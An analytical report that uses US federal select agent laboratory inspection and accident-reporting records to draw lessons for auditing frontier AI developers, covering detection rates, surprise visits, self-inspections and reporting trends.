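# What biosafety inspection records reveal about auditing frontier AI developers

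## How pathogen laboratories are inspected and what AI audits are

With few exceptions, a laboratory in the United States that wants to keep anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus or more than a gram of the poison ricin must register with the federal government, and government inspectors visit it to check that the work is safe and secure. This report examines how much unsafe practice these inspections catch and what that tells people who audit AI developers. Both inspectors and auditors are outsiders with limited time who enter a specialised workplace, depend on what its staff show them, and look for faults that usually do no visible harm. The federal laboratory program dates from 2003 and has a long public record, while AI auditing has very little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) stated that auditing, in the paper's full sense of the word, did not yet exist.

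### Biosafety levels and select agents

Four biosafety levels describe how strictly a laboratory contains the pathogens it handles. Each level combines work practices, containment equipment and building design, and adds to the level below, according to the trade magazine Lab Manager. *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* defines the levels. It is a manual by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency. High-containment laboratories are those at level 3 or 4. A level 3 laboratory needs air that flows inward, so that a leak does not drift into the corridor. Level 4 is maximum containment, for viruses such as Ebola.

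Staff choose the biosafety level through a risk assessment, and the same microbe can require different levels depending on the procedure, the volume and the concentration. An inspector therefore has to judge the reasoning behind the choice as well as the equipment in the room.

A select agent is a pathogen or toxin on the government's list of those that could severely threaten human, animal or plant health. Congress required controls on these agents in a 2002 law on bioterrorism. The detailed rules for agents that endanger people are in eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture enforce the rules through the Federal Select Agent Program. The program's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 230 registered entities, which are organisations, often with several laboratories, that the program has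 approved to hold select agents. Of these, 181 were approved to work at level 3 and 8 at level 4.

The list does not match the biosafety levels. About 65 entities were approved for select agent work at level 2, while a level 3 laboratory that studies only unlisted microbes needs no registration. For example, the list includes the original SARS virus and laboratory-made hybrids of it with the COVID-19 virus, but not the COVID-19 virus itself. Small amounts of toxin are also largely exempt, and one researcher may control up to a milligram of botulinum neurotoxin without registering.

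### Registration, inspection and reporting

To register, an entity submits a list of the agents it wants, the people who will have access, the rooms and the planned work. Inspectors visit to verify this before the program issues a certificate. Under the eCFR rules, a certificate covers one physical location, specific agents and specific activities, and lasts at most three years. The entity may not add a room, an agent or a line of work until the program approves the change. In 2024 the program approved 960 amendments of various kinds. Everyone with access to the agents must also pass an FBI records check.

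Each entity names a Responsible Official, who answers for its compliance. This official must have the authority to act for the entity and be physically present at the site to respond to an accident. Federal Select Agent Program guidance for new officials gives an example of how inspectors apply the presence requirement. In interviews, an official and the official's deputy mentioned times when both were out of town, and the inspectors recorded this as an observation. An observation is one recorded instance of possible noncompliance. It is treated as possible because the entity can respond to it afterwards.

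A CDC division inspects entities that hold only agents regulated for their danger to people, a Department of Agriculture division inspects those that hold only animal or plant agents, and the two normally inspect jointly where an entity holds both kinds. The Department of Agriculture also inspects the CDC's own registered laboratories, to avoid concerns about self-regulation, according to HHS OIG's *CDC Generally Met Its Inspection Goals for the Federal Select Agent Program* (2017), a review by the inspector general of the CDC's parent department. The CDC's regulators likewise refer possible violations at CDC laboratories to the Department of Agriculture. The Department of Agriculture is not an outsider, though, because it runs the program with the CDC.

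The main inspection takes place when an entity renews its registration, typically every three years, and covers all of its registered laboratories and documents. Between renewals, inspectors may make narrower visits to confirm that the entity has fixed earlier faults, follow up on a complaint or an accident, or look at new rooms. They visit Level 4 laboratories every year. Inspectors use Federal Select Agent Program checklists that turn each clause of the regulation into a question answered yes, no or not applicable. The entity then receives a written report, which took 19 business days on average in 2025, according to the program's own figures. The entity must correct the faults inspectors found, and in serious cases the program can suspend or revoke its registration.

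The regulation lets inspectors arrive at any site without notice, but they often give notice. HHS OIG reported that the CDC aimed to make about 30 percent of its inspections unannounced, and that it announced its yearly visits to level 4 laboratories. The program's online system also lets entities preview the items that inspectors will assess.

In the years between inspections, the entity does much of the checking itself. Its Responsible Official must have every registered space inspected each year, document the results and correct any deficiencies. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Policy Statement* (2019) requires these self-inspections to check whether the biosafety and security plans remain appropriate and staff fully carry them out, whether the entity could carry out its incident response plan, and whether everyone with access has had the right training. Staff who distrust internal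 reporting can call anonymous hotlines at the inspectors general of the program's two parent departments, and the official must give all staff the contact details.

Laboratories report accidents separately from inspections. An entity that discovers a theft, loss or release must notify the program immediately and send a full written form within seven calendar days. A theft is the unauthorised removal of an agent, and a loss is a failure to account for one. Entities must also report thefts and losses to law enforcement, and must report them even if the agent is later recovered. A release occurs when a worker is exposed to an agent or an agent escapes its primary barrier, such as a sealed cabinet, and the agent usually stays inside the building. A needlestick, a bite from an infected animal or a spill on an open bench can all qualify. The reporting duty begins at discovery, so an accident produces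 no report if nobody notices it or if the worker does not recognise it as a release.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Brundage and colleagues include models whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. A developer's safety framework is its published set of rules on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). An external assessor is an organisation outside the developer that examines its models, its safety practices or both. An embedded assessor does this from inside the company, with staff-like access. Testing a model means measuring what it can do or tends to do,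 such as whether it will help with a cyberattack. Auditing a company means checking its claims and conduct against a standard, which requires records, interviews and observation of how people make decisions, as well as tests.

A model test is roughly like a test of one safety cabinet, which can pass while someone grows the pathogen in an unregistered room next door. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat a sound finding about one part as a finding about the whole company. An assessor may examine the flagship product while staff use a riskier internal model with wider permissions. The company may change a filter or connect a new tool after the test, so the system in use is no longer the one the assessor saw. Components that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination, for example when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat runs inside software that chains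 many small steps together. Safeguards on the public product do little good if thieves can copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from a poorly guarded server. According to their paper, outside assessments at the end of 2025 still concentrated on models and gave comparatively little attention to safety culture or risk management.

Audits of a company also differ in the standard they apply. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which assesses whether the company follows its safety framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough for the danger. A company could pass the compliance review with a weak framework. Pathogen laboratories also write their own biosafety plans, but the regulation requires procedures sufficient to contain the agent, so an inspector can fault the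 plan as well as a failure to follow it.

### The chance of catching a fault

For any single fault, meaning an unsafe practice or condition, a simple product gives the chance that an inspection catches it:

*chance of detection = (chance the site is inspected at all) × (chance a visit falls while the fault exists) × (chance the inspector recognises it)*

The short names for these terms are coverage, timing and recognition. Suppose that a registered entity leaves a fault in place for 3 months, that it gets one visit at a random moment in every 36 months, and that an inspector who encounters the fault recognises it 70% of the time. The chance of detection is then 1 × 3/36 × 0.7, or about 6%. All these inputs are invented, but varying them shows which term weakens detection most.

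| Fault lasts | Visits | Recognition | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | one in 36 months | 70% | under 0.1% |
| 3 months | one in 36 months | 70% | about 6% |
| 3 months | one in 36 months | 100% | about 8% |
| 3 months | one in 12 months | 70% | about 18% |
| 36 months | one in 36 months | 70% | 70% |

Inspectors who noticed every fault present during a visit would raise the chance of catching a three-month fault only from 6% to 8%, because most such faults begin and end between visits. Tripling the number of visits would raise it far more. For a fault built into the room, such as a badly designed air system, the timing of visits hardly matters, and detection depends on whether the inspector notices the problem.

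Real inspections can be more or less likely to catch a lapse than the example suggests. HHS OIG found a median of two inspections per entity over three years, and two independently timed visits would raise the 6% to about 11%. Entities must also keep training logs, inventories and entry records for three years, the usual gap between renewal inspections, so inspectors can detect a lapse long after it ended if it left a record, which a careless movement at the bench does not. Advance notice makes detection less likely because staff can fix easily corrected faults before the visit, and the timing term for those faults then falls towards zero.

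Coverage was 1 in the example because the fault was in a registered entity, but it can be zero elsewhere. Of the 273 releases reported to the program in 2024, 190 came from unregistered organisations, such as clinical laboratories that found a select agent in a patient's sample. Routine inspections do not cover these organisations or undeclared agents. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* describes a standard form, proposed by the CDC in September 2026, for reporting the discovery of unregistered select agents. The same calculation applies to an AI developer if "site" means a model or an internal system. Coverage is zero for an internal model the assessor doesn't know about, while a change made the week after a test is a matter of timing.

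None of these terms can be inferred from the number of observations that inspectors record. A detection rate is the share of all faults that the system finds, and the total number of faults is usually unknown. HHS OIG counted 8,111 observations by CDC inspectors between 2013 and 2015, which could cover most of the faults or a small part of them. A rising count may mean that laboratories have become worse or that inspectors have become better at finding faults. The count also combines observations of very different severity. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* grades an inadequate door sign as low, a centrifuge without proper safety cups as moderate, and giving an uncleared person access to select agents as serious, yet each can add one to the total.

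Calculating a detection rate requires an estimate of how many faults the inspectors missed. One method is to send two teams separately through the same rooms. If one team finds 20 faults, the other finds 25, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 25 / 10, or 50, and the first team's estimated detection rate is 40%. This method assumes that the teams miss faults independently. Two teams with the same training and checklist will tend to miss the same faults, in which case the true total is higher than 50 and the true rate is lower than 40%.

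## What inspectors find in pathogen laboratories

The fullest public count of inspectors' recorded findings covers 2013 to 2015. HHS OIG reviewed the records of all 275 entities that the CDC's regulators oversaw in those years and counted 500 inspections, with at least one at every entity. Of the 233 entities that stayed registered throughout, 227 had a full renewal inspection and the other six a narrower visit. Coverage of registered entities was therefore close to complete, and the chance of catching a fault depended on when inspectors came and what they recognised. HHS OIG did not check the CDC's data for errors, and it left out entities that held only animal or plant agents.

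### Faults at every entity

Inspectors recorded at least two observations at each of the 275 entities. The median entity had 22 over the three years, and the average was higher, at 29, because a few large entities had far more. The highest total, 161, came from an entity with 39 laboratories, the most of any in the review.

Of the 8,111 observations, 2,554 concerned biosafety and 2,369 concerned security, together 61%. Emergency planning and record-keeping each made up about 13%, and training 7%. Many observations concerned an entity's written plans and procedures. Inspectors faulted the biosafety plan 300 times and the procedures for telling the Responsible Official about a suspected crime 268 times. They found the containment measures too weak for the agent 178 times. The largest group, with 1,857 observations, was departures from the national biosafety manual or the NIH's guidelines on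 genetic engineering. The manual covers buildings and equipment as well as laboratory work.

A second study, *Characterization of Departures from Regulatory Requirements Identified During Inspections* (Bjork and Sosin, 2017), sorted 2,267 biosafety and security observations by subject and risk. They came from 296 CDC-led inspections in 2014 and 2015. The largest group of biosafety observations concerned equipment and facilities (28%), and the largest group of security observations concerned access restrictions (33%). Faults of this kind tend to last, so an inspector can find them on almost any date. Inspectors may also watch staff at work, but the staff know they are being watched. The published counts are therefore better evidence about plans, rooms and records than about daily practice.

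The rules are long and many breaches are minor, so finding faults at every entity does not mean that every entity is dangerous. The Federal Select Agent Program's slide presentation *Analysis of FSAP Inspection Report Departures* covers 3,446 departures from 2019 to 2023, which are observations that the program judged to breach a rule. It grades 75% of them as low in severity, 20% as moderate and 5% as serious.

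Weighting observations by risk can also rank laboratories differently from counting them. In HHS OIG's figures, inspectors recorded a median of 9 observations on yearly visits to level 4 laboratories and 13 on announced renewal inspections. Bjork and Sosin gave each observation a risk score and added up the scores for each inspection. Level 4 inspections had a median biosafety score of 13, compared with 5 for the rest, but a median security score of 0, compared with 4. Commercial entities had the highest median total, 17, and state and local government laboratories had the lowest, 8. These totals grow with the number of observations, so a large site can score worse than a small one without being more careless.

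The average number of findings per inspection fell from about 16 observations in 2013–2015 to fewer than 4 departures in 2019–2023. Laboratories may have improved, but a fourfold fall in a few years probably also reflects a change in counting. The program now separately lists "general concerns", which are weaknesses that do not yet breach a rule and that the entity need not respond to. Inspectors recorded 1,267 of these in 2019–2023, but including them raises the average to only about 5 findings per inspection. Whatever the cause, the two periods do not form a single trend.

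Inspectors may miss a good deal in a single visit. The 130 verification visits of 2013–2015, which checked earlier corrections, still produced an average of 14.6 observations, compared with 17.6 for renewal inspections. If the earlier inspections had found nearly everything and the entities had fixed it, the verification visits should have found much less. However, some of the observations may have been old faults that nobody had corrected or new ones that had arisen since, and inspectors may have made verification visits mainly to the weaker laboratories. The figures therefore do not establish how much the earlier inspections missed.

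### Whether surprise visits find more

The HHS OIG data from 2013–2015 are mixed on whether inspectors find more problems on unannounced visits, even though advance notice lets staff tidy up.

| Type of visit | Announced: visits | Announced: median observations | Unannounced: visits | Unannounced: median observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal | 262 | 13 | 11 | 22 |
| Verification of earlier corrections | 66 | 14 | 64 | 9 |
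| Compliance, after an accident or complaint | 5 | 5 | 20 | 9 |
| All types, including five that were always announced | 405 | 13 | 95 | 10 |

Unannounced renewal inspections had a median of 22 observations, compared with 13 for announced ones. Across all inspection types, however, the median was lower for unannounced inspections (10) than for announced ones (13). The mix of inspection types explains much of this reversal. Renewals, the broadest type, made up 65% of announced inspections but only 12% of unannounced ones. Two thirds of unannounced inspections were verifications.

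Adjusting for the mix of visit types gives an average of about 22 observations for unannounced visits and 16 for announced ones. The adjustment gives both groups the same proportions of renewals, verifications and compliance visits as all 428 visits of these three types. But the result depends heavily on the 11 unannounced renewals, and a few badly run laboratories among them could account for the whole difference. The CDC also had no formal policy for deciding which inspections to announce. If inspectors chose to surprise entities they already distrusted, the higher count would reflect the choice of site as well as the surprise.

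Verification visits are the only type with large numbers of both announced and unannounced visits, and the announced ones found more problems. This may be because more staff are present when inspectors give notice, so inspectors can question more people. Timing may also have contributed. About three quarters of the announced visits took place in 2013 and 2014, soon after the government had changed the rules, when laboratories may have been making more mistakes with the new requirements. About 70% of the unannounced visits came in 2015. The CDC gave notice of more visits in 2013 and 2014 so that it could teach staff the changes. HHS OIG drew no firm conclusion and suggested that the CDC analyse whether surprise visits work better for some types of inspection.

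Unannounced visits look more useful when the severity of observations is taken into account. Bjork and Sosin found that higher-risk observations made up 21% of biosafety observations on unannounced visits and 12% on announced ones. For security observations, the shares were 18% and 7%. The higher-risk observations were most often containment problems in biosafety and inventory discrepancies in security.

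The share of serious faults can rise without any increase in their number if inspectors record fewer minor faults. Suppose an announced visit produces 13 observations and a surprise visit 10, as in the overall medians above. Applying the biosafety shares to those totals gives about 1.6 higher-risk observations for the announced visit and 2.1 for the surprise visit. That is about a third more for the surprise visit, although its share is about three quarters higher. This is only a rough illustration, since it combines figures from two differently constructed datasets.

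Selection also affects these shares. Of the 25 compliance visits in 2013–2015, which followed an accident, a complaint or another specific problem, 20 were unannounced. Inspectors on these visits already have reason to expect a serious fault. Visits to new applicants and newly built rooms were all announced, and staff there may not yet have begun the work that produces the worst faults. Both patterns would make the serious share higher for unannounced visits than for announced ones, even if surprise had no effect.

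The study also came from within the government, and a regulator has an interest in how its inspections look. CDC's *Characterization of regulatory departures identified during inspections* (2017), the agency's peer-review plan for the paper, lists ten internal clearance reviewers, an official from the Department of Agriculture's half of the program and two journal reviewers. Still, the result is unflattering to the agency, because it suggests that the usual announced visits were missing serious faults. Bjork and Sosin suggested making more visits without notice.

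The program stopped unannounced inspections after the COVID-19 pandemic began and resumed them on a large scale in 2023, so the number of surprise visits changed for reasons unrelated to any one laboratory. The table gives the yearly figures from the program's presentation, with percentages and averages calculated from its counts.

| Year | Inspections | Share unannounced | Departures per inspection | Serious departures |
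|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 189 | 48% | 4.4 | 56 |
| 2020 | 149 | 11% | 3.4 | 34 |
| 2021 | 206 | 0% | 3.3 | 34 |
| 2022 | 198 | 2% | 3.3 | 12 |
| 2023 | 198 | 41% | 3.9 | 28 |

The two years with many surprise visits had the most departures per inspection. The presentation gives an average of 3.1 for 2023 and describes a slight decline since 2019, but its 2023 totals of 771 departures and 198 inspections give an average of 3.9. Serious departures more than doubled between 2022 and 2023 as surprise visits returned, although 2021 had more serious departures than 2023 and no surprise visits.

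Most inspections in 2020 were fully remote renewals, and from 2021 many visits combined remote and on-site work. An inspector on a video call may miss what someone in the room would notice, so we cannot attribute the low counts in those years to advance notice alone. The mix of renewals and other visits probably does not explain the dip in 2022, because most entities were due for renewal that year and renewals tend to produce more findings.

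On balance, the evidence suggests that unannounced inspections find more serious faults, but none of it separates the effect of surprise from the choice of laboratory or the method of inspection. The program could test this by randomly selecting half of the entities due for renewal for unannounced inspections. It now conducts enough of these inspections for such a trial. In the first seven months of 2024, 62% of its inspections were unannounced, including some at level 4 laboratories.

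### Self-inspections compared with outside inspections

HHS OIG's *Entities Generally Met Federal Select Agent Program Internal Inspection Requirements* (2018) compared entities' yearly self-inspections with government inspections of the same laboratories. HHS OIG picked 22 of the 75 continuously registered entities that had a renewal inspection in 2015, aiming to cover a range of sizes, types and compliance histories. One had since left the program. Of the remaining 21, 18 said they had inspected all their select agent areas every year from 2013 to 2015.

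Three had not completed all their annual self-inspections. One never inspected itself in those years because its former Responsible Official had not understood the duty. Another checked only its storage room in 2013 and skipped two laboratories where staff used the agents. The third missed 2015 because of holiday schedules. Government inspectors cited the first two but not the third, which they had visited in October 2015, before that year's self-inspection was due.

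HHS OIG compared the government's 2015 inspections with self-inspections at the 20 entities that had inspected themselves at least once, using the self-inspection closest in date to the government's visit. It compared results under the ten parts of the regulation that self-inspections should cover, which it called inspection standards. On average, the entities found faults under about one standard and the government inspectors under five. The government inspectors found biosafety faults at 19 entities and security faults at 18, while 10 entities found biosafety faults themselves and 3 found security faults. The government inspectors also found faults in training at 17 entities and in records at 17, but no more than two entities found a fault of their own in either area. No entity found a fault under a standard where the government inspectors found none.

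The entities' records suggest one reason for the gap. No entity had documented checks of all ten standards, and two entities had documented checks of only two. Every entity had checked biosafety, but only one had a record of checking whether it met its duty to report thefts, losses and releases. The program's website offered no checklist for that subject. Entities may have made checks without recording them, but neither the government inspectors nor the entities' own managers could confirm those checks.

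Timing could also have widened the gap. Six entities inspected themselves an average of 6.7 months after the government visit and may already have fixed the faults that the government inspectors found. The other 14 inspected themselves an average of 3.3 months before the visit, so they had a chance to find the faults first. But timing could have had only a limited effect. The 20 self-inspections found faults under 17 standards in all, counting each entity separately. Even if the 14 early ones accounted for all 17, they would average only 1.2 each. At five of the 14, government inspectors found faults under standards that did not appear in the self-inspection records.

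A renewal inspection also covers three years of documents, while a self-inspection happens every year. Government inspectors in 2015 could therefore find more faults, such as a training session that staff had missed in 2013. But entities that inspected themselves first could correct faults before the government arrived, which would make the gap look smaller than it was.

For biosafety and security, HHS OIG also published the comparison by subsection of the rules, with departures from the biosafety manual and the NIH guidelines as a separate group. These figures allow a rough version of the two-team estimate. In 17 cases, an entity's self-inspection found faults under a particular subsection. Government inspectors cited the same entity under the same subsection in 10 of those cases, and made 77 such citations in all. If the two sides missed faults independently, the estimated detection rate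 is 59% (10/17) for the government inspectors and 13% (10/77) for the self-inspections.

These percentages are uncertain. A fault that an entity repaired before the government visit counts as one the government missed, which biases the 59% downward. Sixteen of the 20 entities used the government's own checklists for at least some of their self-inspections, so both sides probably missed some of the same faults, which biases it upward. Two citations under one subsection may also concern different faults, which would bias it upward too. With only 17 cases, a few changes would alter the result substantially. The program already holds the data for a much better estimate, since it could collect the same pairs from all its registered entities.

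HHS OIG surveyed 24 inspectors, and 15 said self-inspections are not always thorough enough. Six said they often find problems that the entity should have found itself but did not know about. Some blamed the limits of self-policing and a reluctance to write down bad results, while others said entities regard self-inspection as paperwork. The Responsible Official led every self-inspection at 13 of the 20 entities, and 14 told laboratory staff in advance.

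Confusion about the rules also contributed, because the program had not clearly stated which parts of the regulation a self-inspection must cover. The CDC accepted HHS OIG's recommendation to clarify this, and the program then issued its 2019 policy on self-inspections. The comparison therefore describes self-inspection under vague instructions, at 20 entities that HHS OIG did not choose at random. They were also larger than usual, as entities in the original sample averaged seven laboratories, compared with four among all continuously registered entities. Self-inspection may work better now, but the inspection figures published since then do not include the same comparison.

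### What happens after a finding

The program closes most findings without further action once the entity sends proof that it has fixed the fault. For serious or repeated faults, the program can propose a corrective action plan, a voluntary schedule of repairs that the program monitors. An entity that declines must fix everything within 30 days or risk losing its registration. HHS OIG counted 70 compliance actions at 40 of the 275 entities for 2013–2015.

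| Action, 2013–2015 | Number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Referral to the Department of Agriculture | 25 | All closed without further action |
| Referral to the FBI | 19 | All closed without further action |
| Referral to HHS OIG | 6 | Five closed by May 2017 |
| Corrective action plan | 16 | 12 completed by December 2016 |
| Suspension of registration | 4 | All four entities reinstated |
| Revocation or refusal of registration | 0 | |

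A referral asks another agency to investigate and does not itself penalise the entity. Referrals to the Department of Agriculture and the FBI concerned missing vials, or incidents in using or storing agents. Excluding referrals, there were 20 actions, about one for every 400 observations. One of the four suspended entities had inadequate containment procedures, and another had faults in areas such as training, records or security. The other two had made unauthorised transfers or let unauthorised people access the agents.

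A corrective action plan can last more than a year. The entity that had never inspected itself received 55 observations in June 2015, began its plan that November and completed it in October 2016. The entity that had inspected only its storage room in 2013 received 98 observations over the three years and spent about 17 months on a plan. During that time, inspectors made a surprise visit and the entity replaced its Responsible Official.

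Inspections are meant to get faults corrected, and entities do seem to correct most of what inspectors cite, so rare penalties do not by themselves show weak oversight. The Federal Select Agent Program classed 119 of the departures from 2019 to 2023, or about 3%, as repeats, mostly in training and biosafety. That figure is little evidence about faults inspectors have not found, and light consequences give an entity little reason to look hard for its own faults. The program grades a missed self-inspection as moderate and an incomplete one as low.

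### Few penalties as evidence of compliance

The program made 196 inspections in 2024: 119 by the CDC, 24 by the Department of Agriculture and 53 jointly. It did not suspend or revoke any registrations. One entity began a corrective action plan, and the program referred one entity to the Department of Agriculture's investigators over its inventory and records. The program also notified the FBI of 14 matters. Nine were reports of lost agents, most of which turned out to be record-keeping errors, and one was a suspected phishing email.

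The Federal Select Agent Program concluded from this record in its annual report that most registered entities comply with the rules, "as evidenced by the small number of compliance issues identified in this report". Its older web page, *Compliance Infographics*, also stated that the vast majority of laboratories were doing well.

The conclusion may be right, but the number of compliance actions is poor evidence for it. That number depends on how many laboratories have serious problems, how many of those problems inspectors find, and how readily the program acts on them. Suppose 1 in 100 inspected laboratories has a problem that deserves suspension, and inspectors find and suspend half of those laboratories. In a year with 200 inspections, the expected number of suspensions is 1. It is also 1 if 5 in 100 laboratories have such a problem but only a tenth of those are suspended. In both cases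 the chance of a year with no suspensions is about 37%, so such a year doesn't help distinguish careful laboratories from careless ones with weaker oversight. These figures are invented, but whatever the real ones are, the detection rate is needed to estimate how common serious problems are from the number of suspensions.

A year without suspensions can still include serious faults, because the program can respond to one by ordering a single activity to stop, which it calls an immediate action, and leave the rest of the registration in force. Inspectors recorded 28 serious departures in 2023. The program defines a serious departure as an immediate threat to health or security or a sign that the entity needs systemic improvement, and it counts select agents in unregistered space as one. Two of the FBI notifications in 2024 concerned select agents that were found outside registered space or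 were missing from the inventory.

The severity grades are better evidence for the program's view. Serious departures fell from 6.7% of all departures in 2019 to 3.6% in 2023, and most of the others were minor. But the share had dropped to about 5% in 2021 and 2% in 2022 before rising in 2023, when surprise visits returned. If the earlier drop had come only from safer laboratories, surprise visits should have made little difference to the share.

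Less information is available for 2025. In June 2026 the Federal Select Agent Program published a summary of how quickly it had sent out inspection reports in 2025. It issued 164 reports, including 7 for 2024 inspections, and had yet to issue reports on 12 inspections from December 2025. The program warned that the number of reports is not the number of inspections, but these figures imply about 169 inspections in 2025, 14% fewer than in 2024. A lapse in government funding limited the program's operations for 43 days, from October 1 to November 12, or about 12% of the year. The lapse could account for most of the drop if inspections largely stopped.

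The lapse also delayed 19 inspection reports in 2025, which took between 38 and 57 business days to send. The program aims to send each report within 30 business days. It did so every time from 2022 to 2024, but for 88% of reports in 2025. The program tells entities at once about findings that compromise safety or security, but an entity may not learn of a lesser fault until its report arrives. It issued two immediate action observations in 2025, both within 10 business days. From 2019 to 2023, the yearly number of immediate action items ranged from 2 to 11.

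The program appears not to have published an annual report for 2025 by early December 2026. The June summary omits suspensions, corrective action plans and the number of departures by severity, so the public cannot yet tell whether inspectors found fewer faults in 2025 or only made fewer visits.

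## What laboratories report about their own accidents

Inspectors are rarely present when a tube breaks or a glove tears, so the Select Agent Program learns of such accidents mainly from the laboratories. The immediate notice that precedes the seven-day form can be brief. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of theft, loss, or release* (2007) allowed laboratories to give this notice of a theft or loss by telephone, fax or email. Laboratories must report potential events as well as certain ones, according to HHS OIG's *Entities’ Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018), so they should report before they know whether the agent reached anyone.

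Program staff then decide whether the event meets the legal definition and assign it to one of four risk categories, the lowest being minimal or no exposure and the highest being illness. They may also inspect the site or refer the case to an enforcement agency. The two parent departments send Congress a yearly count. CDC (2017) released the counts for 2003 to 2015 after a freedom-of-information request. In 2008, 4 of 116 reports involved an apparent violation. One of these, about a cow that caught brucellosis next to a research site, led to a $425,000 penalty.

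### The record for 2013 to 2015

HHS OIG counted 341 events that entities under the CDC's oversight reported in these three years, including 287 releases, 37 losses and no thefts. The program classed the other 17 as "incidents", which did not meet the definition of a release, loss or theft but could have led to one. An example would be an air leak from a containment area that held no select agent.

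The most common releases were escapes from primary containment (88), spills (69) and failures of protective equipment (53). In one escape, staff taking inventory found a frozen vial with a broken lid. In one spill, about 200 millilitres leaked from a defective mixing barrel and may have exposed staff to a neurotoxin. One equipment failure was a torn glove that a worker noticed after experiments with Ebola virus.

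Only one release led to an illness. Plates of a select agent spilled during transport, and a worker tested positive for antibodies and received treatment. The program put 283 of the other releases in the category "potential exposure". Because 99% of releases fall into one category, the scale does little to separate a near miss from a serious exposure.

Most losses were failures of record-keeping. In 24 cases the vials did not match the inventory, and in 12 the entity had no record of what had happened to missing or discarded material. In one case, vials went missing in transport and were later found intact.

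Only 74 of the 275 entities reported anything. Their median was two events, but one entity reported 56, or 16% of the total. If every entity had been equally likely to report each event, chance alone would have left about 80 entities with no reports (275 × e^(−341/275)), but 201 had none. Entities therefore differ greatly in how many accidents they have, how readily they report them, or both. The entity with 56 reports could be careless, or large and conscientious. CDC officials worried more about the entities that reported nothing for years, because some may have been failing to report.

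### Why the count rose

The table gives the number of loss and release reports for the whole program, including those from unregistered laboratories. The 2020 figures come from USDA and HHS's *Report to Congress* (2021), and the 2024 figures come from the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report.

| Period | Reports of loss or release | Workers with a confirmed infection |
|---|---|---|
| February 2003–2006 | 83 | 7 |
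| 2007 | 71 | 1 |
| 2008 | 116 | 1 |
| 2009 | 243 | 1 |
| 2010 | 275 | 2 |
| 2011 | 247 | 1 |
| 2012 | 247 | 0 |
| 2013 | 219 | 2 |
| 2014 | 195 | 3 |
| 2015 | 245 | 0 |
| 2020 | 171 | 1 |
| 2024 | 282 | 0 |

The 2024 total consists of 273 releases and 9 losses. In 2018 the total was 201, according to USDA and HHS (2022).

News reports treated the early growth as a growth in accidents. In October 2007 an article appeared under the headline Claims Journal's *Report Finds Accidents at Nation’s High-Risk Biolabs Increasing* (2007). But the number of reports depends on more than the accident rate:

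*expected reports = amount of work × accidents per unit of work × share of accidents reported*

Doubling any one of these terms doubles the count, and a change in what qualifies as a release can move it too.

Better reporting probably explains most of the jump in reports between 2007 and 2010. The program posted guidance on what to report in February 2008 and added example scenarios in June 2010, according to the National Select Agent Registry's *SA Gram*, its index of notices to laboratories. Infections did not rise with the reports. From 2003 to 2006 the program received about 21 reports a year and confirmed seven infections in workers. From 2009 to 2011 it received about 255 a year and confirmed four. If accidents had become twelve times as common, infections should have increased too. But prompt reporting gets antibiotics to workers sooner, which could have hidden some increase in accidents.

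Much of the new reporting came from clinical and diagnostic laboratories. In 2008, 35 reports concerned possible exposures from the kind of samples these laboratories handle. In 2010, unregistered laboratories sent 153 reports of work done outside a safety cabinet, mostly with samples from patients whose infections nobody had yet identified. The categories are not identical, but the difference of 118 is about three quarters of the total increase in reports between those years.

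Changes in counting account for another part of the increase. The 2008 figure leaves out 38 forms that the program judged not to describe a loss or release, while the 2009 figure includes 30 such forms. Without those 30, the count rose from 116 to 213 instead of 243. The meaning of a "confirmed" release also changed. In 2009 it meant an exposure that had made someone ill, and the program confirmed one. The 2014 report counted every release that met the regulatory definition, which gave 168. Comparing the two figures would wrongly suggest a surge in accidents.

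Future counts will have similar breaks, partly because the list of select agents changed in January 2025. If the government adopts the form proposed in September 2026, discoveries of unregistered agents will also no longer be reported on the theft, loss and release form, as *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* describes. The number of those forms could then fall even if no laboratory became safer.

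More work, or riskier work, can also raise the count. The 2020 figure was probably low because the pandemic disrupted laboratories, so growth since then is partly a recovery.

### Registered and unregistered laboratories

Registered entities reported 69 releases in 2020 and 83 in 2024. Unregistered laboratories reported 89 and 190 in the same years, accounting for 88% of the total rise. Inspectors do not routinely visit unregistered laboratories, so the total rise is very weak evidence that safety worsened at the sites they do visit.

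The causes differ as sharply as the numbers. The table shows the causes that USDA and HHS recorded for 2020. Six reports from registered entities listed two causes each, so the column for registered entities adds up to 75.

| Cause of release, 2020 | Registered | Unregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Work outside a safety cabinet or similar equipment | 8 | 84 |
| Equipment or mechanical failure | 19 | 0 |
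| Spill | 16 | 1 |
| Failure of protective equipment | 13 | 0 |
| Needlestick or other sharp object | 12 | 1 |
| Departure from procedure or training | 2 | 3 |
| Other | 5 | 0 |

A registered entity knows which agent it is handling, and its accidents are mostly failures of its containment barriers, but a hospital laboratory often doesn't know what a sample contains. A technician may open a culture plate on an ordinary bench, as is normal for routine samples, and learn days later that it contained *Brucella*, a bacterium that spreads easily through laboratory air. The accident report then covers everyone who was nearby.

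For this reason, unregistered laboratories account for an even larger share of the people who received health services than of the releases. In 2024, laboratories gave health services to 945 people after releases, and 876 of them (93%) were at unregistered laboratories. Unregistered laboratories averaged about 4.6 people per release, compared with 0.8 at registered entities. The services range from a symptom check to preventive antibiotics, so 945 is not a count of injuries. The program recorded no illness from any of these releases and agreed with the laboratories that 42 of the 273 releases posed little or no risk of exposure.

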